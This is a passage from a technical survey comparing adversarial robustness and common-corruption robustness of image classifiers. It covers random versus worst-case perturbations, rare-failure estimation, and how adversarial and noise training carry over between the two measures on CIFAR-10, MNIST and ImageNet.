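Comparing attack success rate (ASR) with corruption accuracy changes both the perturbations and the averaging, but researchers can also change one at a time.

Drawing perturbations at random from the attacker's ball replaces the worst case with an average while keeping the same set of allowed perturbations. Robey, Chamon and colleagues did this in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), using an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.4% clean accuracy. For each test image they drew 100 perturbations uniformly from the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, and the network classified 91.3% of the perturbed images correctly. Under PGD, a many-step gradient attack, its accuracy in the same ball was 1.25%. The next table compares these figures with those for Ford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network on corrupted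 images.

| Perturbations | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball, 8/255 | 91.3% | 1.3% |
| Common corruptions | 76.3% | at most 58% |

The last entry is an upper bound rather than a measured accuracy. Ford and colleagues' network has 58% accuracy on the noise corruptions, so its accuracy is at most 58% when an adversary picks the worst corruption for each image.

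For ordinary networks, the low accuracy under attack comes from taking the worst case. A 90-point drop within one network is hard to explain any other way. On average, perturbations from the ball do less damage than the corruptions, though the 15-point difference between the averages is only rough because the two rows come from different networks.

### Random noise of different shapes and sizes

A ball of radius 8/255 is too small for random noise to do much harm. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness of Machine Learning Classifiers*, proposed taking the radius from the dataset itself. They found the smallest L-infinity distance between any two CIFAR-10 images of different classes, about 54/255, and used half of it, 27/255. Balls of this radius around images of different classes never overlap, so a classifier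 could in principle label every point in them correctly and lose no accuracy to the noise.

The results are averages over 20 runs with wide residual networks. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 91.7% on clean images to 59.3% under uniform random noise of up to 27/255. With noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255), close to the usual attack budget, accuracy was still 89.2%. The robustness score is the change in accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is -35% for the 27/255 noise.

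The score can also be positive. A network trained on noise of up to 27/255 classified 86.1% of clean images correctly and 88.2% of noisy ones. Siedel, Vock and colleagues suggest that misclassified images tend to lie near the decision boundary, where noise can easily move them to the correct side. They also found nothing special about the separation distance, since accuracy declines smoothly on both sides of it. Using that distance does mean the tester doesn't have to choose a radius by hand.

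Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, extended the test to nine norms, from L0 (which sets a few pixel values to their extremes) to L-infinity, with ten sizes for each. They also picked six kinds of noise that people can barely see, including L2 noise of size 0.5, the usual L2 attack budget for CIFAR-10. These six raised the error of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network by an average of 17% relative to its clean error of 5.4%, an increase of less than one percentage point.

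Their results also show that the kind of perturbation matters when both scores are averages. The next table gives the error rates of a CIFAR-100 network, averaged separately over the nine norms and over 15 corruptions that don't involve noise, such as blur and fog.

| Training | Clean error | Random Lp noise | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| L2 noise up to 2.5 | 29.0% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
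| Mixture of L0, L2 and L-infinity noise | 26.0% | 28.4% | 41.8% |

Training on L2 noise lowered the error under random Lp noise by almost 19 points but didn't help with the other corruptions. Training on the mixture lowered the error on those by about four points. Accuracy under attack is so low because it is measured on the worst case, but two robustness scores can rank networks differently even without an attacker.

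Robustness carried over well between norms, except to and from L0. Siedel, Shao and colleagues found that random L1 and L2 noise often covers the same region of input space, while L0 noise almost never falls inside an L2 ball. Testing many Lp norms with p above zero is therefore largely redundant.

### How many random trials equal one attack?

Random testing can find adversarial examples if it runs for long enough. If each independent draw around one image causes an error with probability $p$, then $N$ draws find at least one error with probability

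$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

For $p = 0.001$, the probability that at least one of 1,000 draws succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 draws. Like the distance formula for Gaussian noise, this formula applies to a single image, not to an average over a test set.

In high dimensions, $p$ can be far too small for this to work. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 gives all 3,072 pixel values weights of the same size $w$, some positive and some negative. FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of $3072w\varepsilon$. If each value instead moves by a random amount drawn uniformly from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, most of the contributions cancel. The score then changes with a standard deviation of $w\varepsilon\sqrt{3072/3} = 32w\varepsilon$, so the drop from FGSM is 96 standard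 deviations.

If a tenth of that effect is enough to cause an error, the effect of random noise has to be at least 9.6 standard deviations from its mean, which happens less than once in $10^{21}$ draws. At a million draws per second, it would take more than 20 million years to have an even chance of finding the error. FGSM needs only one gradient to find it, because the gradient gives the harmful direction for all 3,072 values at once.

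Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, give figures that allow a similar comparison on a real network. They measured the loss of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in an L-infinity ball of radius 0.03. The largest loss among 500 random draws was about 1.2, averaged over test images. PGD also took 500 steps, in ten runs of 50, and reached an average of 18.1. (A gradient step costs a few times as much as a random draw, which hardly matters here.)

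Errors of tiny probability still matter when there is an attacker. How soon random noise hits one depends on the share of the ball they occupy, but whether a gradient search finds one depends mostly on whether the loss rises towards it. An attacker who has found such an error can also reuse the same altered image, whereas noise would have to hit the region by luck each time. For a camera with a noisy sensor and no attacker, an error with probability $10^{-21}$ is harmless.

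### The worst rotation, the worst fog

An adversary can also search among natural changes. Rice and colleagues did this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling by up to 10% and crops of up to four pixels. An ordinary network had an average loss of 0.45 under random changes and 5.6 under the worst ones found. Training on such changes reduced these losses to 0.19 and 2.0.

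Taking the worst case raises the loss a lot here too, though less than in the L-infinity ball, where an ordinary network's loss rose from 0.45 to 18.1. Rice and colleagues report only losses for this experiment, and accuracy can't be inferred from them because a few badly misclassified images can dominate an average loss. They also estimated the worst loss with a random walk that favours harmful changes, so the true worst loss may be higher.

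Random search was much more effective for these natural changes. The largest loss in 500 random draws was about 70% of the worst loss found, compared with 7% in the L-infinity ball. A likely reason is that these changes have only five parameters (a flip, an angle, a scale and two crop offsets), so harmful settings take up a larger share of the possibilities than they do among 3,072 pixel values. When a perturbation has few parameters, a tester without gradients can come fairly close to the worst case by trying many random settings.

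Worst-case accuracy is even easier to measure on a benchmark such as ImageNet-C, which contains only 75 versions of each image. The tester can run all of them and count an image as correct only if the network classifies every version correctly. Unlike a measured ASR, the resulting accuracy is exact for the images in the benchmark. If a paper reports only averages, they still give an upper bound on this accuracy. For example, AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise, so it can classify at most 7.7% of images correctly under all 75 conditions. Its average accuracy on corrupted images is about 21%.

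Such a worst-case score would depend heavily on the highest severity in the benchmark, much as ASR depends on $\varepsilon$. A single corruption that hides the object completely could bring the score close to zero for any network. Rice and colleagues mention earlier work that applied adversarial training to weather corruptions and changes in lighting, which also requires a limit on how strong the perturbations can be.

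### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice and colleagues argue that people usually want something between the two extremes. An average can hide a small region of serious errors, and a worst case may depend on a perturbation that will never occur by chance. For perturbations $\delta$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$ and a loss $\ell$, they define

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mu}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta), y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

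and average it over the test images. At $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the largest loss. Suppose one perturbation in a thousand has a loss of 10 and the others have 0.1. The result is 0.11 for $q = 1$, 5.0 for $q = 10$ and 9.3 for $q = 100$.

Plain sampling underestimates the result for large $q$, because it rarely hits the perturbations that matter most. Rice and colleagues therefore use a random walk that starts by exploring the ball evenly and gradually favours higher losses, with the gradient as a guide. These are their estimates for CIFAR-10, with the loss under PGD in the last column:

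| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The ordinary network has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at $q = 1$ but a higher loss at $q = 10$, so a fairly small move away from the average reverses their order. Even at $q = 1{,}000$, though, the ordinary network's estimated loss is less than a third of its loss under PGD. The value of $q$ is also hard to interpret, since one can't easily say whether a medical scanner needs $q = 10$ or $q = 100$.

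Robey and colleagues use a tolerance $\rho$ instead, which has a plainer meaning. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly under at least a share $1-\rho$ of random perturbations:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big] \ge 1 - \rho.$$

Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network passed this test on 86.4% of images at $\rho = 0.1$ and on 79.2% at $\rho = 0.01$. A network they trained specifically for this kind of robustness passed on 88.6% at $\rho = 0.01$, meaning it was right on 99% of the ball around each of those images. Its accuracy under a PGD attack was still only 0.7%.

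Their theory helps explain this. For two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier and an L2 ball, they show that tolerating errors on a share $\rho$ of perturbations is like facing an attacker with a smaller budget. This budget is the distance from the centre at which a plane cuts off a share $\rho$ of the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, it is only 8.6% of the radius for a tolerance of one in a million. Lowering the tolerance from one in a million to zero therefore accounts for almost the whole difference between the average and the worst case.

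Under a hard threshold, an image with a failure probability just above $\rho$ counts the same as one that always fails. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) considers a softer penalty, which for two classes equals the failure probability divided by $\rho$, capped at 1. As $\rho$ approaches zero, any failure probability above zero gets the full penalty.

### Estimating very small failure probabilities

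Checking a failure tolerance of one in a billion by plain sampling takes billions of draws per image. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the failure probability itself using multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones.

For a classifier, the method scores each perturbation by how far the best wrong class is ahead of the original class, so the score is negative until the label changes. It starts with 10,000 random perturbations and keeps the tenth with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy at random without letting its score fall below the lowest score kept. Repeating this eventually produces errors, and multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the failure probability. A probability of $10^{-10}$ takes about ten rounds.

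"A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness" tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws found no failure for eight of the 172. Splitting found failures for all 172, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. By the repeated-trials formula, finding no failure in $10^{10}$ draws suggests, at 95% confidence, a failure probability below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

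In their MNIST experiments, Webb and colleagues stopped the search at $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, and treated anything smaller as zero. If the estimates are accurate, the share of images below this cutoff is at least as large as the share with no errors at all, so it is an upper bound on true robustness, as is measured accuracy under attack.

They concede that the method may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, because the nearest error may then matter more than how common errors are. That error could lie in a region whose probability is below the cutoff, or even exactly zero. In the linear example, an error that needs half of FGSM's full effect has a probability far below $10^{-109}$, so such probabilities are plausible.

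### Probabilistic robustness next to accuracy under attack

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared robustness to random perturbations with robustness to attacks across 229 networks and seven datasets. Its "probabilistic robustness" is the share of random perturbations that leave a correct answer correct, averaged over the images that the network initially classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is a share of all images. The next table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results with uniform noise. The two "all images" columns give probabilistic robustness multiplied by clean accuracy, which doesn't count any initial errors that noise corrects.

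| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, initially correct | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 81.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose. At a noise limit of 0.03, whether this holds depends on which images are counted. The adversarially trained network fails least often on images it classified correctly without noise, but over all images it is about ten percentage points less accurate than the other two networks because it misclassifies more clean images. At a limit of 0.1, it is the most accurate of the three on both sets of images.

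Its ASR is about 45%, while random noise of up to 0.03 makes it fail only 0.4% of the time. Adversarial training has narrowed the gap between random and worst-case failures, but the gap is still very large.

The same difference in denominators seems to explain why Zhang and colleagues disagree with Robey and colleagues, whose method beat adversarial training at $\rho = 0.01$. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite and suspected an inconsistency in the earlier code, because it included images that the network misclassified from the start. But Robey and colleagues' formula counts those images as failures, because it requires the correct label. Recalculated over all images, Zhang and colleagues' 98.0% for adversarial training becomes 82.2%, almost the same as the 82.3% that Robey and colleagues reported.

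Unlike ASR, probabilistic robustness also depends on the chosen noise distribution, just as corruption accuracy depends on the weights of the corruptions. At a nominal noise size of 0.1, the ordinary network's probabilistic robustness on initially correct images was 61.7% for uniform noise and 44.2% for Gaussian noise.

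## Does training for one kind of robustness improve the other?

Ford and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of robustness go together by measuring both in four CIFAR-10 networks of the same type. One network had ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues had trained another adversarially, with L-infinity attacks of up to 8/255. Ford and colleagues trained the other two on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of up to 0.1 or 0.4. The table shows the accuracy of all four on CIFAR-10-C.

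| Training | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Pixelation and JPEG | Most severe contrast change | Most severe fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 58.5% | 75.6% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 77.8% | 85.4% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 19.4% | 38.0% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 82.1% | 18.0% | 24.0% |

Adversarial training raised average corruption accuracy by almost five points, although the network never saw a corrupted image in training. The whole gain came from four of the 15 corruptions, the three kinds of noise and frosted glass. Accuracy on frosted glass rose from 51.1% to 80.2%. On the other 11 corruptions, the adversarially trained network averaged about 1.5 points lower than the ordinary one.

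The largest accuracy losses are on contrast and fog, and they grow with severity. The adversarially trained network is 8 points behind the ordinary one on the mildest contrast change and 30 points behind on the most severe. Noise training lowers accuracy even more here. Both corruptions mainly alter the coarse, slowly varying parts of an image, which may be why both training methods fail on them.

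The amount of noise used in training also matters. Of the four networks, the one trained with σ up to 0.1 had the best average, and the one trained with σ up to 0.4 had the worst. A network trained on noisy images can still be unreliable on new images with the same noise. Ford and colleagues trained a network at σ = 0.15 that correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

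### The MNIST exception

Ford and colleagues expected better adversarial robustness to improve accuracy on noisy images, but on MNIST it didn't. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which resists small L-infinity changes, was about 19 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network on images with Gaussian noise. With pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

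The likely cause is that the network rounds pixels to black or white, as described earlier. For example, if an attacker brightens a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding at 0.5 turns it back to 0. The network can therefore resist L-infinity attacks that change each pixel by well under 0.5 without becoming more robust to other changes.

If all 784 pixels in an image were black, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 would push around 37 of them past 0.5, and rounding would turn each of these changes of slightly over 0.5 into a change of 1. Pepper noise moves a white pixel all the way to black, so rounding can't undo it.

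Rounding explains why adversarial training didn't help with pepper noise, but not the 54-point drop in accuracy. Lack of practice with flipped pixels doesn't explain the drop either. The later layers may have had no such practice, because rounding removed the attacks during training, but the ordinary network had none either.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) give further evidence for the rounding explanation in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They tested Mądry and colleagues' network on MNIST-C, a set of 15 corruptions for MNIST, and found 75.6% accuracy, against 86.9% for an ordinary network. Both networks had 98% accuracy on shot noise, which gets weaker in darker areas and leaves black pixels black. On impulse noise, which can flip pixels completely, Mądry and colleagues' network had 55% accuracy and the ordinary network had 96%. On changed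 brightness, which can lift the whole background towards the threshold, the figures were 27% and 88%.

Adversarial training with L2 attacks lowered accuracy on MNIST-C much less, from 89.8% to 87.0%. An L2 attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change on a few pixels and push them past the rounding threshold, so rounding is a poorer defence. The MNIST exception therefore seems to depend on both an L-infinity limit and images that are almost entirely black and white. Rounding every pixel of a colour photograph would destroy much of the picture.

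### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Rusak and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The table gives the attack success rate for L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.001, calculated from their accuracies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
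| Ordinary | 75.2% | 39.2% | 18.1% | 76% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.4% | 28.1% | 63% |
| Adversarial noise | 75.7% | 51.1% | 28.6% | 62% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 58.5% | 3% |

The adversarially trained network is by far the best under attack and the worst on corrupted images. Adversarial training also lowered the ImageNet-C accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-152, from 45.0% to 35.0%.

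Most of the ten-point drop in ResNet-50's ImageNet-C accuracy after adversarial training comes from lower clean accuracy. The ordinary network keeps 52% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, and the adversarially trained one keeps 48%. If the adversarially trained network had also kept 52%, its ImageNet-C accuracy would be 31.5%, and about three quarters of the drop would remain.

The rest comes from fog and contrast. Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 5.8% in fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% under changed contrast. On the other 13 corruptions, the adversarially trained network keeps 54% of its clean accuracy, compared with 51% for the ordinary one. Its absolute accuracy is also higher on pixelation (53.4% against 44.8%), JPEG compression and frosted glass. Adversarial training therefore helps somewhat with these 13 corruptions, but not enough to make up for the loss of 15 points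 of clean accuracy.

Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are the same for every image. Its ImageNet-C accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 21.1% for an ordinary AlexNet. The whole gain came from the noise corruptions. Without them, the trained version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.1% against 23.9%).

Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported that adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial attacks, improved corruption robustness on a smaller version of ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues note that later work found this defence doesn't increase adversarial robustness. The result therefore can't show that resisting attacks makes a network better on corruptions.

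### Noise training under attack

The middle rows of the table show transfer in the other direction, from noise training to adversarial robustness. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under L-infinity attack from 18.1% to 28.1%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.125, it raised accuracy from 41.1% to 49.0%, compared with 58.1% for adversarial training.

These budgets are tiny. RobustBench's L-infinity budget for ImageNet is 4/255, about 16 times larger than 0.001. At 0.001, the attack breaks 63% of the noise-trained network's correct answers, so the network would probably have little accuracy left at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 network had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Noise training moves errors farther from clean images, but not far enough to protect against the attacks that researchers normally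 use.

"Adversarial noise" in the table is a method developed by Rusak and colleagues that falls between the two kinds of training. A second network, the noise generator, learns which distribution of random noise causes the most classification errors. The classifier then trains on that noise, the generator adapts to the updated classifier, and the two keep alternating. In the version shown here, the generator draws the noise for each pixel independently and without seeing the image, so it can find the most harmful noise distribution but not the most harmful perturbation of a particular image.

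This made the network much more tolerant of noise. Rusak and colleagues measured how long a noise vector had to be, in L2 norm, before it caused an error on the median test image:

| Training | Gaussian noise | Worst noise distribution found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 95.4 |

Compared with Gaussian training, the new method tripled the tolerance for the worst noise distribution, but it raised accuracy under an L-infinity attack only from 28.1% to 28.6%. Protection against the worst distribution of independent noise adds almost no protection against an attacker who coordinates the changes to all pixels.

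On MNIST, noise training improved both measures. It raised MNIST-C accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%, and accuracy under L-infinity attacks of size 0.1 from 55.8% to 73.6%. L-infinity adversarial training, by contrast, lowers corruption accuracy on this dataset.

### Choosing the training radius

Most of these comparisons use adversarially trained networks that other researchers built to resist attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, asked what happens if the training budget, or radius, is instead chosen to suit corruptions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different L-infinity radii and tested them on CIFAR-10-C:

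| Training radius | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 74.5% |
| 1/255 | 82.7% |
| 8/255 | 73.8% |

Adversarial training with a perturbation radius of 1/255 raises accuracy on corrupted inputs by eight percentage points, but the usual radius of 8/255 lowers it by almost one. Kireev and colleagues explain that a larger radius makes the network more stable but lowers its clean accuracy, and that this loss eventually outweighs the benefit. At the best radius, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%.

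Training against L2 attacks worked slightly better, with 83.4% accuracy on corrupted inputs at a radius of 0.1, a fifth of the usual L2 test budget. The best radius varies between corruptions, from 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell even at the smallest radius tested, so overly strong training attacks don't fully explain these losses.

Training on such small attacks surprisingly helps against much larger corruptions. The average L2 distance between a clean CIFAR-10 image and its corrupted copy ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change. For Gaussian noise, the flat-boundary formula may explain why the training helps. If adversarial training moves a flat boundary from a distance of 0.2 to 0.3, the error rate at σ = 0.1 falls from 2.3% to 0.13%, even though a typical noisy image is 5.54 away from the clean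 one. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism operates for other corruptions, but they don't prove it.

Adversarial robustness doesn't extend much beyond the training radius. A network trained at 1/255 may do much better than an ordinary one on corruptions and against attacks of 1/255, but it should still fail under most attacks of 8/255. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, no single radius gives the best result on both measures. A small radius improves both over ordinary training, but increasing it further improves resistance to strong attacks while lowering corruption accuracy.

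Adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 can raise or lower accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the network and how it was trained. Ford and colleagues' network gained almost five points, whereas Kireev and colleagues' lost 0.7. Kireev and colleagues point to their smaller network and different training settings. The lists of corruptions also differ slightly, but Ford and colleagues' average leaves out Gaussian noise, which probably made their gain smaller rather than larger.

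On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the 1,000 classes, the gains were small even with a carefully chosen radius. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with L-infinity training and 48.4% with L2 training. Kireev and colleagues chose each radius using the same corruptions they reported, which favours the methods that have a radius to tune, although they say that choosing it on separate corruptions gave the same results. The 0.2-point gain from L-infinity training could easily be chance. The 0.9-point gain from L2 training is more convincing, but much smaller than the nine-point gain on CIFAR-10.

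### Why noise training gives such different results

The details of noise training matter about as much as the radius does for adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues compared adding Gaussian noise to every training image with adding it to only half of them:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on all images | 80.5% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 85.0% | 55.2% |
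| L2 adversarial | 83.4% | 48.4% |

Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call σ-overfitting. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise of a given σ has about the same length, so a network that sees only noisy images trains on a thin shell around each clean image. It can do well on that shell but worse inside and outside it. When they trained a network at σ = 0.05 and varied the test noise, its loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose for both weaker and stronger noise. Adding clean images to the training data reduces this problem. Adversarial training avoids it because the attacker may use any perturbation in the ball, including a short one.

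Including clean images in training may explain why Rusak and colleagues saw a larger benefit from noise training on ImageNet than Ford and colleagues did. Rusak and colleagues left half of each training batch clean, while Ford and colleagues added noise to every image, with a randomly chosen σ. Both trained an Inception v3 network and tested it on the released ImageNet-C files. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.2% for Rusak and colleagues, and from 38.8% to 42.7% for Ford and colleagues. But Rusak and colleagues also started from an already trained network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clean images.

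The scores for noise training also call for some caution, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues therefore report results without the noise group. Gaussian training still raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the remaining 12 corruptions from 42.3% to 47.1%, so it also helped with corruptions other than noise. Fog and contrast again showed no gain.

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on corrupted images when combined with other methods. Kireev and colleagues developed a variant in which the attacker perturbs the network's internal activations as well as the image. Adding it to AugMix, which trains on mixtures of differently distorted copies of each image, raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on ImageNet-100-C. The 2.5-point gain on ImageNet-100-C is larger than the 1.3 points the variant gave alone, so adversarial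 training may be more useful there as a supplement to other distortions than as a replacement for them.

### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs. They trained some networks on attacks and one on ten common perturbations, including noise, blur, translation and hidden parts of the image. They then tested each network on both attacks and common perturbations. They measured robustness by retention, which is accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean images.

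Training on the ten perturbations raised the average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97 but gave almost no protection from a white-box PGD attack. Under that attack, the network scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for a network with ordinary training and 0.42 for one trained on PGD. Training on PGD did not improve the average score on the ten perturbations, which was 0.85, the same as with ordinary training.

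That unchanged average hides large changes in both directions:

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training made the network perform better under noise and blur and worse under changes in contrast, and Ford and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Resistance to attacks is therefore related to how a network handles corruptions. The two are "independent" only in the sense that adversarial training leaves average performance across this set of perturbations unchanged.

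The average depends on which perturbations Laugros and colleagues included. They kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because training on any one noise helped with the others, and likewise for blur. They also dropped JPEG compression because it hardly affected the ordinary network. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur. Weighting their scores for noise, blur, contrast and brightness as ImageNet-C does gives an average of 0.82 for the ordinary network and 0.91 for the PGD-trained one, which would suggest that adversarial training helps considerably.

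Retention also doesn't reflect any loss of clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83% for the ordinary network but don't report it for the adversarially trained ones. If PGD training lowered clean accuracy, it also lowered accuracy on perturbed images, even though the retention score didn't change. Similarly, the retention of Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell only from 52% to 48%, while its accuracy on corrupted images fell by ten points.

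The result in the other direction depends partly on the strength of the attack. Laugros and colleagues used L-infinity budgets between about 1/255 and 13/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. These are five to fifty times the budget at which Rusak and colleagues found a benefit from noise training. An attack that reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero can't reveal a small improvement.

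But scores were far from zero under weaker, black-box attacks, which were computed on a different network. Under FGSM, the ordinary network scored 0.68 and the one trained on common perturbations scored 0.67. Attack strength therefore can't be the whole explanation. The choice of training data probably matters too, because Gaussian noise was only one of the ten perturbations, and there is no obvious reason why training on flipped or rotated pictures should protect against small changes to individual pixels.

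The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest:

| Study | Test images | Training radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 8/255 | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 1/255 | 74.5% | 82.7% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 8/255 | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| Kireev and colleagues | ImageNet-100-C | Tuned, L2 | 47.5% | 48.4% |
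| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C | Not tuned to corruptions | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Laugros and colleagues | Own set, five classes | About 1/255 to 13/255 | 0.85 (retention) | 0.85 (retention) |

The radius accounts for a nine-point difference on CIFAR-10-C, more than any other factor that a study has varied in isolation. The dataset also seems to matter, since even a tuned radius gave little improvement on ImageNet-100. This is probably because telling 100 or 1,000 classes apart depends more on fine detail, which adversarial training tends to suppress, but none of these experiments tests this directly. The choice of corruptions explains most of Laugros and colleagues' null result.

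Adversarial training raised accuracy retention under noise and blur in Laugros and colleagues' experiments, but it made Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 worse at both Gaussian noise and defocus blur, even relative to the model's clean accuracy. The two studies differ in the number of classes, the training radius and the strength of the corruptions, so it isn't possible to say which of these explains the disagreement.

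### Larger and pretrained networks

These experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and many current networks are first pretrained on very large image collections. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares four versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different training data. Their failure rates range from 13.2% to 25.8% at the middle severity of ImageNet-C, but only from 6.3% to 9.5% on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and other renditions, where two of the four networks swap ranks. The paper concludes that selecting training data carefully matters more than having more of it, and that the effect differs between kinds of perturbation. Pretraining data can change corruption accuracy about as much as the choice of training radius did on CIFAR-10.

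Pretraining doesn't make robustness to one corruption carry over to all others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on blurred or noisy images. The "adversarial" in the title refers to this blur and noise, not to attacks. Training on blur improved accuracy on new blurred images, and training on noise improved accuracy on new noisy images, with larger gains from stronger corruption. Neither helped or harmed accuracy on the other family of corruptions. This fits Laugros and colleagues' finding that robustness to blur doesn't help with Gaussian noise better than it fits Rusak and colleagues' finding that training on well-tuned noise has broad benefits.

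Adversarially trained networks have also improved since Rusak and colleagues' comparison. Their ResNet-50 had 60.5% clean accuracy, while the leading ImageNet entry in RobustBench's May 2026 list has 78.6%, and 59.7% under attacks of 4/255. Lower clean accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the ResNet-50's loss on ImageNet-C, so a current adversarially trained network may well be more accurate on corrupted images than an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training wouldn't necessarily be the cause, because the newer network probably also benefits from a better architecture and more training data. A fair test would compare it with an ordinarily trained network of the same design and measure accuracy on fog and contrast separately.

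## Do frequency and shape preferences predict both measures?

Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation tend to make networks more accurate on noisy images and less accurate on foggy or low-contrast ones. A common explanation is that these methods change which image features a network relies on, such as coarse or fine detail, or shape or texture. If a preference for one kind of feature predicted both attack success rate (ASR) and corruption accuracy, the two measures would share a cause.

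### Images as sums of waves

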